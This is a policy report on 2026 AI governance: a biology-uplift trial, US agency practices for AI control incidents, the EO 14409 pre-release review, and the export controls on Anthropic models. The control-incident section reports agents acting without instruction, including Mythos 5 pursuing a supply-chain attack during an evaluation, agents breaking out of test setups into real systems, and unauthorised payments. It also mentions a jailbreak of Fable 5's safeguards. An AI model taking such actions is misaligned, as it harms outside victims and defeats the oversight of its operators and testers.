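An evaluator can let a model attack a simulated network from start to finish. A chatbot can't do laboratory work, so its danger in biology depends on what a person manages to do with its advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that studied this directly at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The trial was not a government test, but it bears on the biological thresholds that governments and developers use.

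The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks of four-hour sessions to teach themselves tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the study tested capability rather than safeguards. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%).

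Nine successes are too few to compare the groups with any precision, so these figures don't show that AI didn't help. The trial's 95% interval ranges from AI users being about a quarter as likely to succeed as the other group to being 2.6 times as likely. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

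There were some signs that AI helped modestly. Participants with AI reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than those without it, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it. Hong and colleagues later analyzed all the tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

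The trial ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, though the researchers note that newer specialised tools make fewer such errors. A model without these errors could help novices much more, but it still couldn't do the physical work for them.

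Experts might also have got more out of the same models. A novice may spend a week on a wrong sequence, whereas a trained biologist may spot the error and ask a better question. The trial is therefore relevant to thresholds about novices, such as OpenAI's High level for biology. It provides very little evidence about Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns whether a model can replace scarce specialists for a well-funded team. On the other hand, the researchers did not ask participants to find the materials, set up a laboratory and join all the steps together, as a real novice would have to. They warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

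### When the model itself causes the harm

The network and biology tests both concern misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, published ten voluntary practices to address a different danger. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents.

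The agencies define an "SI control incident" (SI stands for Super Intelligence) as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of it. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, but the National Law Review points out that here the AI system is the source. This emphasis is recent. In May, the NIST presentation *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) linked the working definition of an AI incident to cases where the AI is the victim or target.

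The agencies count an agent's action as a control incident only if it was "uninstructed". If a criminal asks an agent to break into a company and it complies, that is misuse. If an attacker plants hidden instructions on a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies still count its actions as instructed. But if a tester tells an agent to attack a practice server, and it finds a way onto the internet and breaks into a stranger's computer, that is a control incident. The intrusions into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal resemble this case. The agencies' other examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery. They call an event that almost became a control incident a "near-miss".

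Safeguards against misuse offer limited protection here. A classifier that looks for harmful requests may find nothing to block, because the person asked for something legitimate. The agencies instead tell operators to limit what an agent can reach, monitor what it does and be ready to shut it down. They advise operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They also say a company should start a training run or test only if its senior leaders accept the risk, and restart after an incident only once it has checked that the agent is contained.

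Testing a model can put outsiders at risk before anyone decides whether to release it. Evaluators need unreleased agents with reduced safeguards for capability tests. CISA says the voluntary incident practices it issued with NIST and the NSA apply particularly to such agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

UK AISI had its own incident when agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during what it called a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published an investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. By then it had tightened the security of its tests. It had also begun to look for this behaviour in simulations, and on 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more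 often than earlier OpenAI models. This kind of test shows what a model tends to do unasked, which a score on a hacking exercise or a strong classifier would not reveal.

Governments will still depend on developers for much of their information about control incidents. The agencies ask companies to tell those affected and to share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA, but this reporting is voluntary except where existing law requires it. A National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, which could give them some force in court.

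NIST's guidance gives less help to outsiders harmed by AI agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and says the true number is probably above 80. By this count, about half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or testing an agent, so the guidance was not written for them. Mitiga has a commercial interest in such warnings, and the higher figure is the writer's own tally, but the gap in the guidance is real. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a broader update to its incident advice, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

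## The US review of models before release

CAISI can test an unreleased model, but it has no power to delay its release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate, voluntary review for models with strong cyber capabilities. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump had postponed an earlier ceremony less than two weeks before, over concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's lead in technology.

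### The text of the order

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), to use the order's full title, divides the work among these officials:

| Task | Who leads or decides | Who advises |
|---|---|---|
| Design the review within 60 days | The Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), through the NSA; the Department of Homeland Security, through CISA | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's assistant for science and technology; the Commerce Department, through NIST |
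| Set the threshold of cyber capability | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director; the assistant for science and technology; the director of CISA; others from the Department of War |
| Choose trusted partners | Developers and "the Federal Government" together | Nobody named |

The review has two parts. Under section 3(a), the agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a model above the NSA director's threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". Under section 3(b), they design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government early access to a covered model, and work with officials to pick the trusted partners who get it next. It is not entirely clear whether the NSA director also decides if each model is covered, because under section 3(b) developers settle that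 with "the Federal Government".

The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, only advises on the design and has no listed role in setting the threshold. A good reason to give the NSA this job is that it probably knows which attacks work against well-defended networks, which UK AISI's published simulations could not measure. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, so it may have its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws. The order calls for limits on how officials use a model during the review and leaves the details to the framework.

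The threshold depends on cyber capability alone. A model that could help a team design a new biological virus would fall outside the review if it was only average at hacking. The focus is probably this narrow because the order arose from alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own policy, by contrast, has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons but none for cyber capability.

The order's 30-day review period comes before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and the public launch comes later. News reports usually describe the review as lasting up to 30 days before release. If a developer gives officials a model on 1 March and opens it to partners on 31 March, officials could then ask it to wait another two months before the public launch without exceeding any limit in the order. The order also has no rule for what happens if the 30 days run out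 while officials are still worried.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because it applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including export control. Section 5 also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that felt forced into a review could not sue under section 3(c) alone.

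The order assigns responsibility for measuring capability and choosing the threshold. It does not provide for judging whether a model's safeguards hold, which was the issue when the government acted against Fable 5 ten days later. It also gives developers no way to appeal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the work relies on existing funds and that the order does not specify the resources and roles needed for technical tasks such as building the benchmark.

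### GPT-5.6

Officials had until 1 August to finish the threshold and the framework, but OpenAI had a new model ready in June. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to launch the model only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources for these details, described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. One source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

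OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the Critical cyber level in the company's own framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. On the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while generating about a third as much output. OpenAI compared Sol with its own definition of Critical, while the government seems to have compared it with a model that Anthropic had kept from the public. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they support different decisions.

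OpenAI blamed the government only in part for the limited launch of GPT-5.6. It wrote that it was also releasing the model in phases partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way of using a model. But it said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. Altman was blunter in a post reproduced in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calling the limited preview "bad news" and saying OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

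It is unclear how much say the government had over the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, which might mean only that it sent a list. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the government first had to clear customers, which would amount to a veto. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service. The AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy noted in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the selection criteria were still unpublished in August, and objected that researchers and smaller firms have no standing to negotiate for a place.

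CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, and OpenAI announced the launch date late that night. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported the news on 8 July, along with a White House official's denial that the government had approved anything. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

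Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* Altman did not say what the changes were, so nobody outside the talks can judge whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer. If OpenAI fixed serious weaknesses in its safeguards, the public benefited from a delay of less than two weeks.

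The process also looked quite different from the one in the order. Lutnick and CAISI were prominent, although the order makes Commerce an adviser, and none of these accounts mentions the NSA. The delay came between the release to partners and the public release, and the order sets no limit on that period.

### The framework that companies could not photograph

On 3 August a White House official said the administration had completed the framework by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," the official told Axios.

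Officials presented the framework to selected companies the next day and did not let them scan or photograph it. The companies have since been working largely from memory, according to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Almost everything the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended those meetings or were briefed on them.

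According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes the test more narrowly, as state-of-the-art performance in cybersecurity and hacking. Ramkumar's sources expected the test to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might fall outside it. If Axios' description is closer to the text, officials may have some room to consider biological risks too, even though the order's threshold is limited to cyber.

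Reviewers from several parts of the administration would examine a model. They would keep it in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. These precautions matter because anyone who stole the model's parameters could run it without safeguards. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems that collect sensitive details about models could themselves attract attackers.

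Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. A test of an early version can be badly out of date by launch day, and a near-final version lets reviewers attack the safeguards that customers will get. But late submission leaves the developer little time to fix the problems reviewers find. By then the developer has probably also planned a launch and promised the product to customers, so even a short delay is expensive and an official's request is harder to refuse.

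Other questions were still open in September, including how a company should approach the government and who would review its model. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model more or less relies on developers knowing when they have built one. It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment on this, and Britain did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

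The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that their models cause before release, such as the Hugging Face attack. The administration has since begun to address reporting through the Super Intelligence Force. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, said in October that it was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that one of the task force's committees will work on ways for developers to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks.

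The White House has faced repeated calls to publish the framework. A coalition from the left and right asked for its release in September (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), and several senators have written to the administration for information. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it on 13 October, and apparently also in early December, when officials met companies to set dates for their separate voluntary accord.

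### Why open-weight models are exempt

Officials told companies on 4 August that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Axios reports that the text also rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after their release. *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials at the same meeting said they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, so the exemption may not last.

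The exemption probably changes little for Chinese models, because the review is voluntary and Chinese companies have little reason to give the US government their unreleased models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework was never going to be the right tool for models such as Kimi K3.

The exemption matters more for American developers because they might agree to a review, and nobody can recall their open-weight models if officials find a danger later. The best argument for the exemption is that open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by months, which gives defenders time to use the closed models to repair flaws first. This argument gets weaker as the gap narrows. It also leaves out safeguards, since an open-weight model that only matches last spring's closed models may still be the first with those abilities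 that criminals can run without a classifier monitoring their use.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wants to support American open-source AI. Some of the companies that build it are less sure that being exempt from the voluntary review helps them. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not know whether they could submit their models, and that some feared customers would prefer closed models with what looked like government approval. If they did, a developer could lose more business from being exempt than from being reviewed.

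### Is this licensing in practice?

In law, a licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. No law makes it illegal to release a frontier model without the government's approval. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, accepts this but argues that the administration has built the functional equivalent of a licensing system, in which officials set the standards and decide who gets early access and when the public can have the model. Conner works for a left-leaning think tank and strongly criticises the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the system a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

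The White House denies that companies need its permission to release a model. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios about GPT-5.6. The official said that companies alone choose when and how widely to release a model, that any testing or meetings are voluntary, and that the June order bars mandatory licensing.

One argument for the critics' view is that the threshold is classified, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. This secrecy makes developers dependent on officials for information and makes it harder to plan a release without the government. But it does not oblige them to get permission, and they can ignore the answer or never ask. The order also allows officials to share their assessments with developers, so a company that takes part may learn roughly where it stands.

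Early access also gives the government influence, because officials help choose who gets it. A bank or power company that gets a model weeks before its rivals or attackers has an advantage, which creates an obvious risk of favouritism among partners. The government gains less influence over developers, who can arrange early access without it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. De Mooy suggests that developers would have a stronger incentive if they could tell customers that their model had completed the government's security review. That would make the review commercially attractive, as many voluntary certificates are, but it would not make the review a licence.

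The critics' most persuasive argument is that the government could use other powers against a developer that skips the review. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. Conner describes this as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. Section 5 of the order leaves that power intact. Ramkumar reports that industry executives consider it risky to bypass the review, particularly if someone raises a safety concern afterwards. A developer that thinks its model could be shut down after launch has good reason to get officials' agreement first, even if nobody threatens it.

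Still, there is no direct evidence that this fear explains OpenAI's decision. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Anthropic says the order against it followed a report of a jailbreak, so its case does not show that the government punishes companies for declining a review. Conner's claim that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests goes further than this evidence.

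The White House's account also has problems. Its offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch, Lutnick reportedly wanted the relevant agencies to have "approved" the model, and OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leadership, according to Smillie. Altman had told his staff that the limited rollout was not the company's preferred approach. The law did not require OpenAI to get permission, but it is hard to believe that OpenAI alone decided the timing and scope of this release.

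The two sides would predict different outcomes if a leading developer refused such a request. If participation is voluntary, the developer could launch on schedule without penalty. If the critics are right, officials would find another power to use, or the developer would give in because it expected them to. The GPT-5.6 release doesn't settle the question because OpenAI agreed to the request. "Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of that release, since a company waited for officials before it sold its product to the public. The case for calling the whole framework a licensing system is weaker, because GPT-5.6 came out before officials had finished the framework, and the reported exemptions would leave out open-weight models and perhaps some large developers.

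If the critics are right, developers also lack the protections of an ordinary licensing system, where applicants can normally read the criteria, get a decision with reasons and appeal against a refusal. Under an informal system, developers have to guess what will satisfy officials, which is why Thierer expects it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach.

### Classified tests and public thresholds

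The White House has said little about why it keeps the framework private, and it did not respond when Semafor asked. There are good reasons to classify the cyber benchmark. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model on them, on purpose or by accident, and the score would be a poor measure of the model's skill on other targets. A developer that wanted to avoid review could also hold its model just below the threshold. The tasks may also draw on flaws or methods that the NSA wants to keep secret from foreign governments.

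These reasons do not apply to most of what the framework reportedly contains. An attacker would gain little from knowing when the 30 days begin, how a company can apply to become a trusted partner or which office makes the decision. Cairncross has argued for a "flexible" framework and said that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. He may be right that fixed technical standards would quickly become outdated, but officials can revise a published document as often as a secret one.

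Secrecy also makes the review less useful. People familiar with the August meeting told Semafor that companies left out of it may not volunteer their models, because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. Officials might then miss a capable model from a newer company, which is the kind of model a review should catch.

De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, and proposes that it publish the thresholds but keep the tests classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades. Companies could look up the encryption key length or processor speed at which the rules applied, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

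A comparable threshold for AI is harder to write, because hacking ability has no single unit. De Mooy discusses the amount of computation used in training, which a developer knows in advance. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. But if better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need 5 × 10²⁵ and fall below the federal threshold. Further training can also add dangerous skills with little extra computation. De Mooy therefore treats computation as a way to decide which models need a closer look, alongside tests of what they can do.

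The government could also publish a description of the capability that concerns it. It might say that a model is covered if it can take over a well-defended corporate network without human help. It could still keep the test network and its flaws secret. Developers could then build their own version of the test and estimate the result before approaching the NSA. The two tests would sometimes give different results, and officials would still decide which models are covered. Publishing the description would reveal little, since OpenAI already publishes a similar definition of its Critical level.

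De Mooy would also set a maximum length for the review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained its basis. Reviewers could let the release proceed, attach conditions, limit it, delay it for a fixed period or restrict it under that power. The developer would get written reasons, with secret details removed, and could appeal to another government authority.

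This would shift the burden of an unfinished review from the developer to the government. Developers could plan much more easily, and officials could no longer extend a delay just by asking more questions. But officials who were still unsure on the last day might impose export controls, which are far more disruptive than another week of testing. De Mooy's option of a fixed delay to gather more evidence reduces that risk, as long as officials cannot keep renewing it.

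She also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, as well as prompt public notice of any restriction. Under such rules, OpenAI would have received written reasons for the limited launch of GPT-5.6, and the government would have told the public about the restriction and its basis. Instead, the public had to piece them together from a company blog post and unnamed sources.

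## Export controls as a way to stop a released model

Executive Order 14409 gave officials no power to block a model, but it left their older powers in place. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used trade law to force two AI models off the market. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Until June 2026, BIS had applied these controls to AI almost entirely by restricting sales of advanced chips, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

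### From a licence requirement to a worldwide shutdown

In the simplest case, an export means sending an item out of the United States, and a licence is the government's permission to do so. The rules also cover some transfers that never cross a border. If a company in California gives controlled source code to an engineer from India, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not "foreign persons" under the rules, so giving the same engineer the code would not be a deemed export once they had a green card.

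Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials that his researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards (Nolan, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, 2026).

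A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Formally, Anthropic could apply for a licence, but it had none that evening, so it had to cut off foreign users immediately.

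Anthropic and government officials disagree about whether the company had a fair chance to fix the problem. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote that officials had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and export controls were a last resort. On either account, less than two days passed between Jassy's warning and the letter.

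Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. Knowing their location would not have been enough, because a foreign student in Texas is still a foreign person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies build models into internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents, so Anthropic may see only a company's account and not the employee behind a request. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. It later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship and nationality data, according to the law firm's analysis on Mondaq.

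Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The exemption included foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). More than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos 5, but the exemption did not cover Fable 5. Lutnick also wrote, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

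Mythos 5 came back first, even though it has fewer safeguards, because officials could decide whether to trust a hundred named organisations. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users, so its return depended on how well its classifiers worked.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public on 1 July. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited, and Anthropic said it would coordinate with the government to expand it to more American and foreign partners, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government therefore kept some influence over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended.

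The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 June to 30 June. Some sources say 19 days, either because they count both the first and last day or because they count to 1 July, when the public could use Fable 5 again.

### What the letter relied on

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a type that BIS sends to single companies. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop companies from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

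Lutnick cited two legal powers. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act provides for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used its power over emerging technologies before.

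News organisations that saw the letter described its reasons differently. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both descriptions are probably fair. Section 744.22 applies only if there is a risk of military intelligence use, so Lutnick had to name that risk, but he apparently gave no facts to support it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic could tell from the letter which legal category its models fell into, but not what it had to fix.

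The cited rule also concerns only a short list of countries, whereas the licence requirement covered people from every foreign country, including Britain and Canada. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person. They accept that the models' reported hacking ability gives the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis. The government could also argue that a spy agency can easily open an account through a front company in a friendly country. This is a reasonable argument for checking customers outside China and Russia, but it hardly explains requiring a licence for Anthropic's own engineers.

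Commerce may also have skipped a required period for public notice and comment. Section 4817 lets the secretary control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", according to the text on LegalFix, and subsection (a) requires that period. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked about this in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked what evidence Commerce had and who could decide to restore access.

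Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through BIS's process for licence applications. He may be right about that, but the House members were asking about the separate process for identifying an emerging technology. The government's better argument is that, under the same section, informing a person that a licence is required is a form of interim control. An interim control would be of little use if the secretary had to consult the public for months before imposing it.

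### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Rozenshtein considers whether the government might be trying to control the model's parameters, its outputs, or any access to the running model. The parameters fit export law best, because anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. But Fable 5's parameters never left the servers, so controlling them alone would not have affected ordinary customers. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers the company might need to repair the safeguards.

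The argument for controlling a model's outputs relies on the regulations' definition of "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for a foreign user, Commerce could argue that Anthropic had exported that information. But the letter applied to the models themselves, and Lutnick did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone develop.

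Access is the hardest to defend as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if nobody transfers technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that in a 2016 rule BIS distinguished potential access to a technology from actually revealing it. A Fable user sends a prompt and reads an answer without ever seeing the code or parameters.

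The government could reply that the answers can reveal enough to copy the model. In a process called distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to do this. In response to this argument, the Harvard essay compares the answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule.

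Comparing distillation to reconstructing source code may understate the problem, since reconstruction is slow and distillation can work on a large scale. But distillation takes many questions, so it is a better reason to investigate suspicious accounts than to require a licence for a Canadian lawyer to ask a single question.

The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. The bill alone is weak evidence, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims, but the bill and 17 years of BIS advice together make the government's case for controlling access look doubtful.

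### What a court could review

Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act (text on govinfo) lists the parts that do not apply, with two exceptions. The listed parts include the duty to consult the public before making a rule and the chapter that lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. The exemption lets officials act quickly on secret information.

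In August a federal judge struck down one of the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designations of Anthropic, partly because it violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Because of the exemption, someone challenging the June letter could not simply make the same argument. Courts have generally remained willing to hear claims that an agency violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the power Congress gave it, but the second kind of claim is hard to win. A judge might therefore decide the case on the technical question of whether access counts as an export, without ever deciding whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify the letter.

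Legion LegalTech, the California company whose Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion also said it would seek an emergency order to block enforcement during the case. Anthropic, which had the most direct interest in suing, did not join the case and kept negotiating.

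Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. The government could then argue that the court had nothing left to stop, and Legion could reply that Commerce might impose them again. If judges accept the government's argument, Commerce could repeatedly impose short-term controls without a court ever deciding whether they are legal. Press accounts describe Legion's complaint but no ruling.

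### Free speech and the power of Congress

Some lawyers and policy writers think the US First Amendment's protection of free speech extends to AI models or the ways people use them. The lawyer Preston Byrne argues that a person using a language model is both a speaker and a listener, so restricting that use restricts expression. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, thinks the creation, distribution and use of frontier AI should count as protected expression. He accepts that this would limit some regulation of models and prefers to regulate the companies that build them.

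The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both men in *The Once And Future Fable #5* and is unconvinced. He argues that governments already regulate many things that resemble speech as much as an AI model does. If courts did protect all uses of a model, he expects the government would turn to a stricter control and stop developers from training powerful models at all. This is a prediction about politics and doesn't settle what the Constitution means.

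The argument for protection seems strongest for outputs, because people ask for them and read them. A general answer about how computer viruses work is close to a textbook. Working attack code is also text, but the government could say it wants to control what the code does, not any idea it expresses. Parameters are further from ordinary speech, because they are billions of numbers that people don't read to learn a developer's opinion. A developer that publishes them for researchers to study would have a better claim to protection than one that keeps them on its own servers.

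The letter also formally restricted only transfers abroad and to foreign persons. Most American users lost Fable 5 because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. The government could argue that Anthropic chose to cut them off, while a challenger could argue that officials left the company no other way to comply.

Legion also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials". Congress barred the president from using a different law, on economic sanctions, to restrict such materials. The Harvard essay points out that the export regulations lack this limit, although they have a similar exception for software that its developer has already distributed widely. Lutnick used the export law, so Legion would need to convince the court that the limit still matters.

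Legion says Congress did not give Commerce any power over hosted AI models, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that Congress and BIS built these controls around separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas customers can use a hosted model at any time. In recent years the Supreme Court has also expected clear wording from Congress before letting an agency claim a major new power over the economy.

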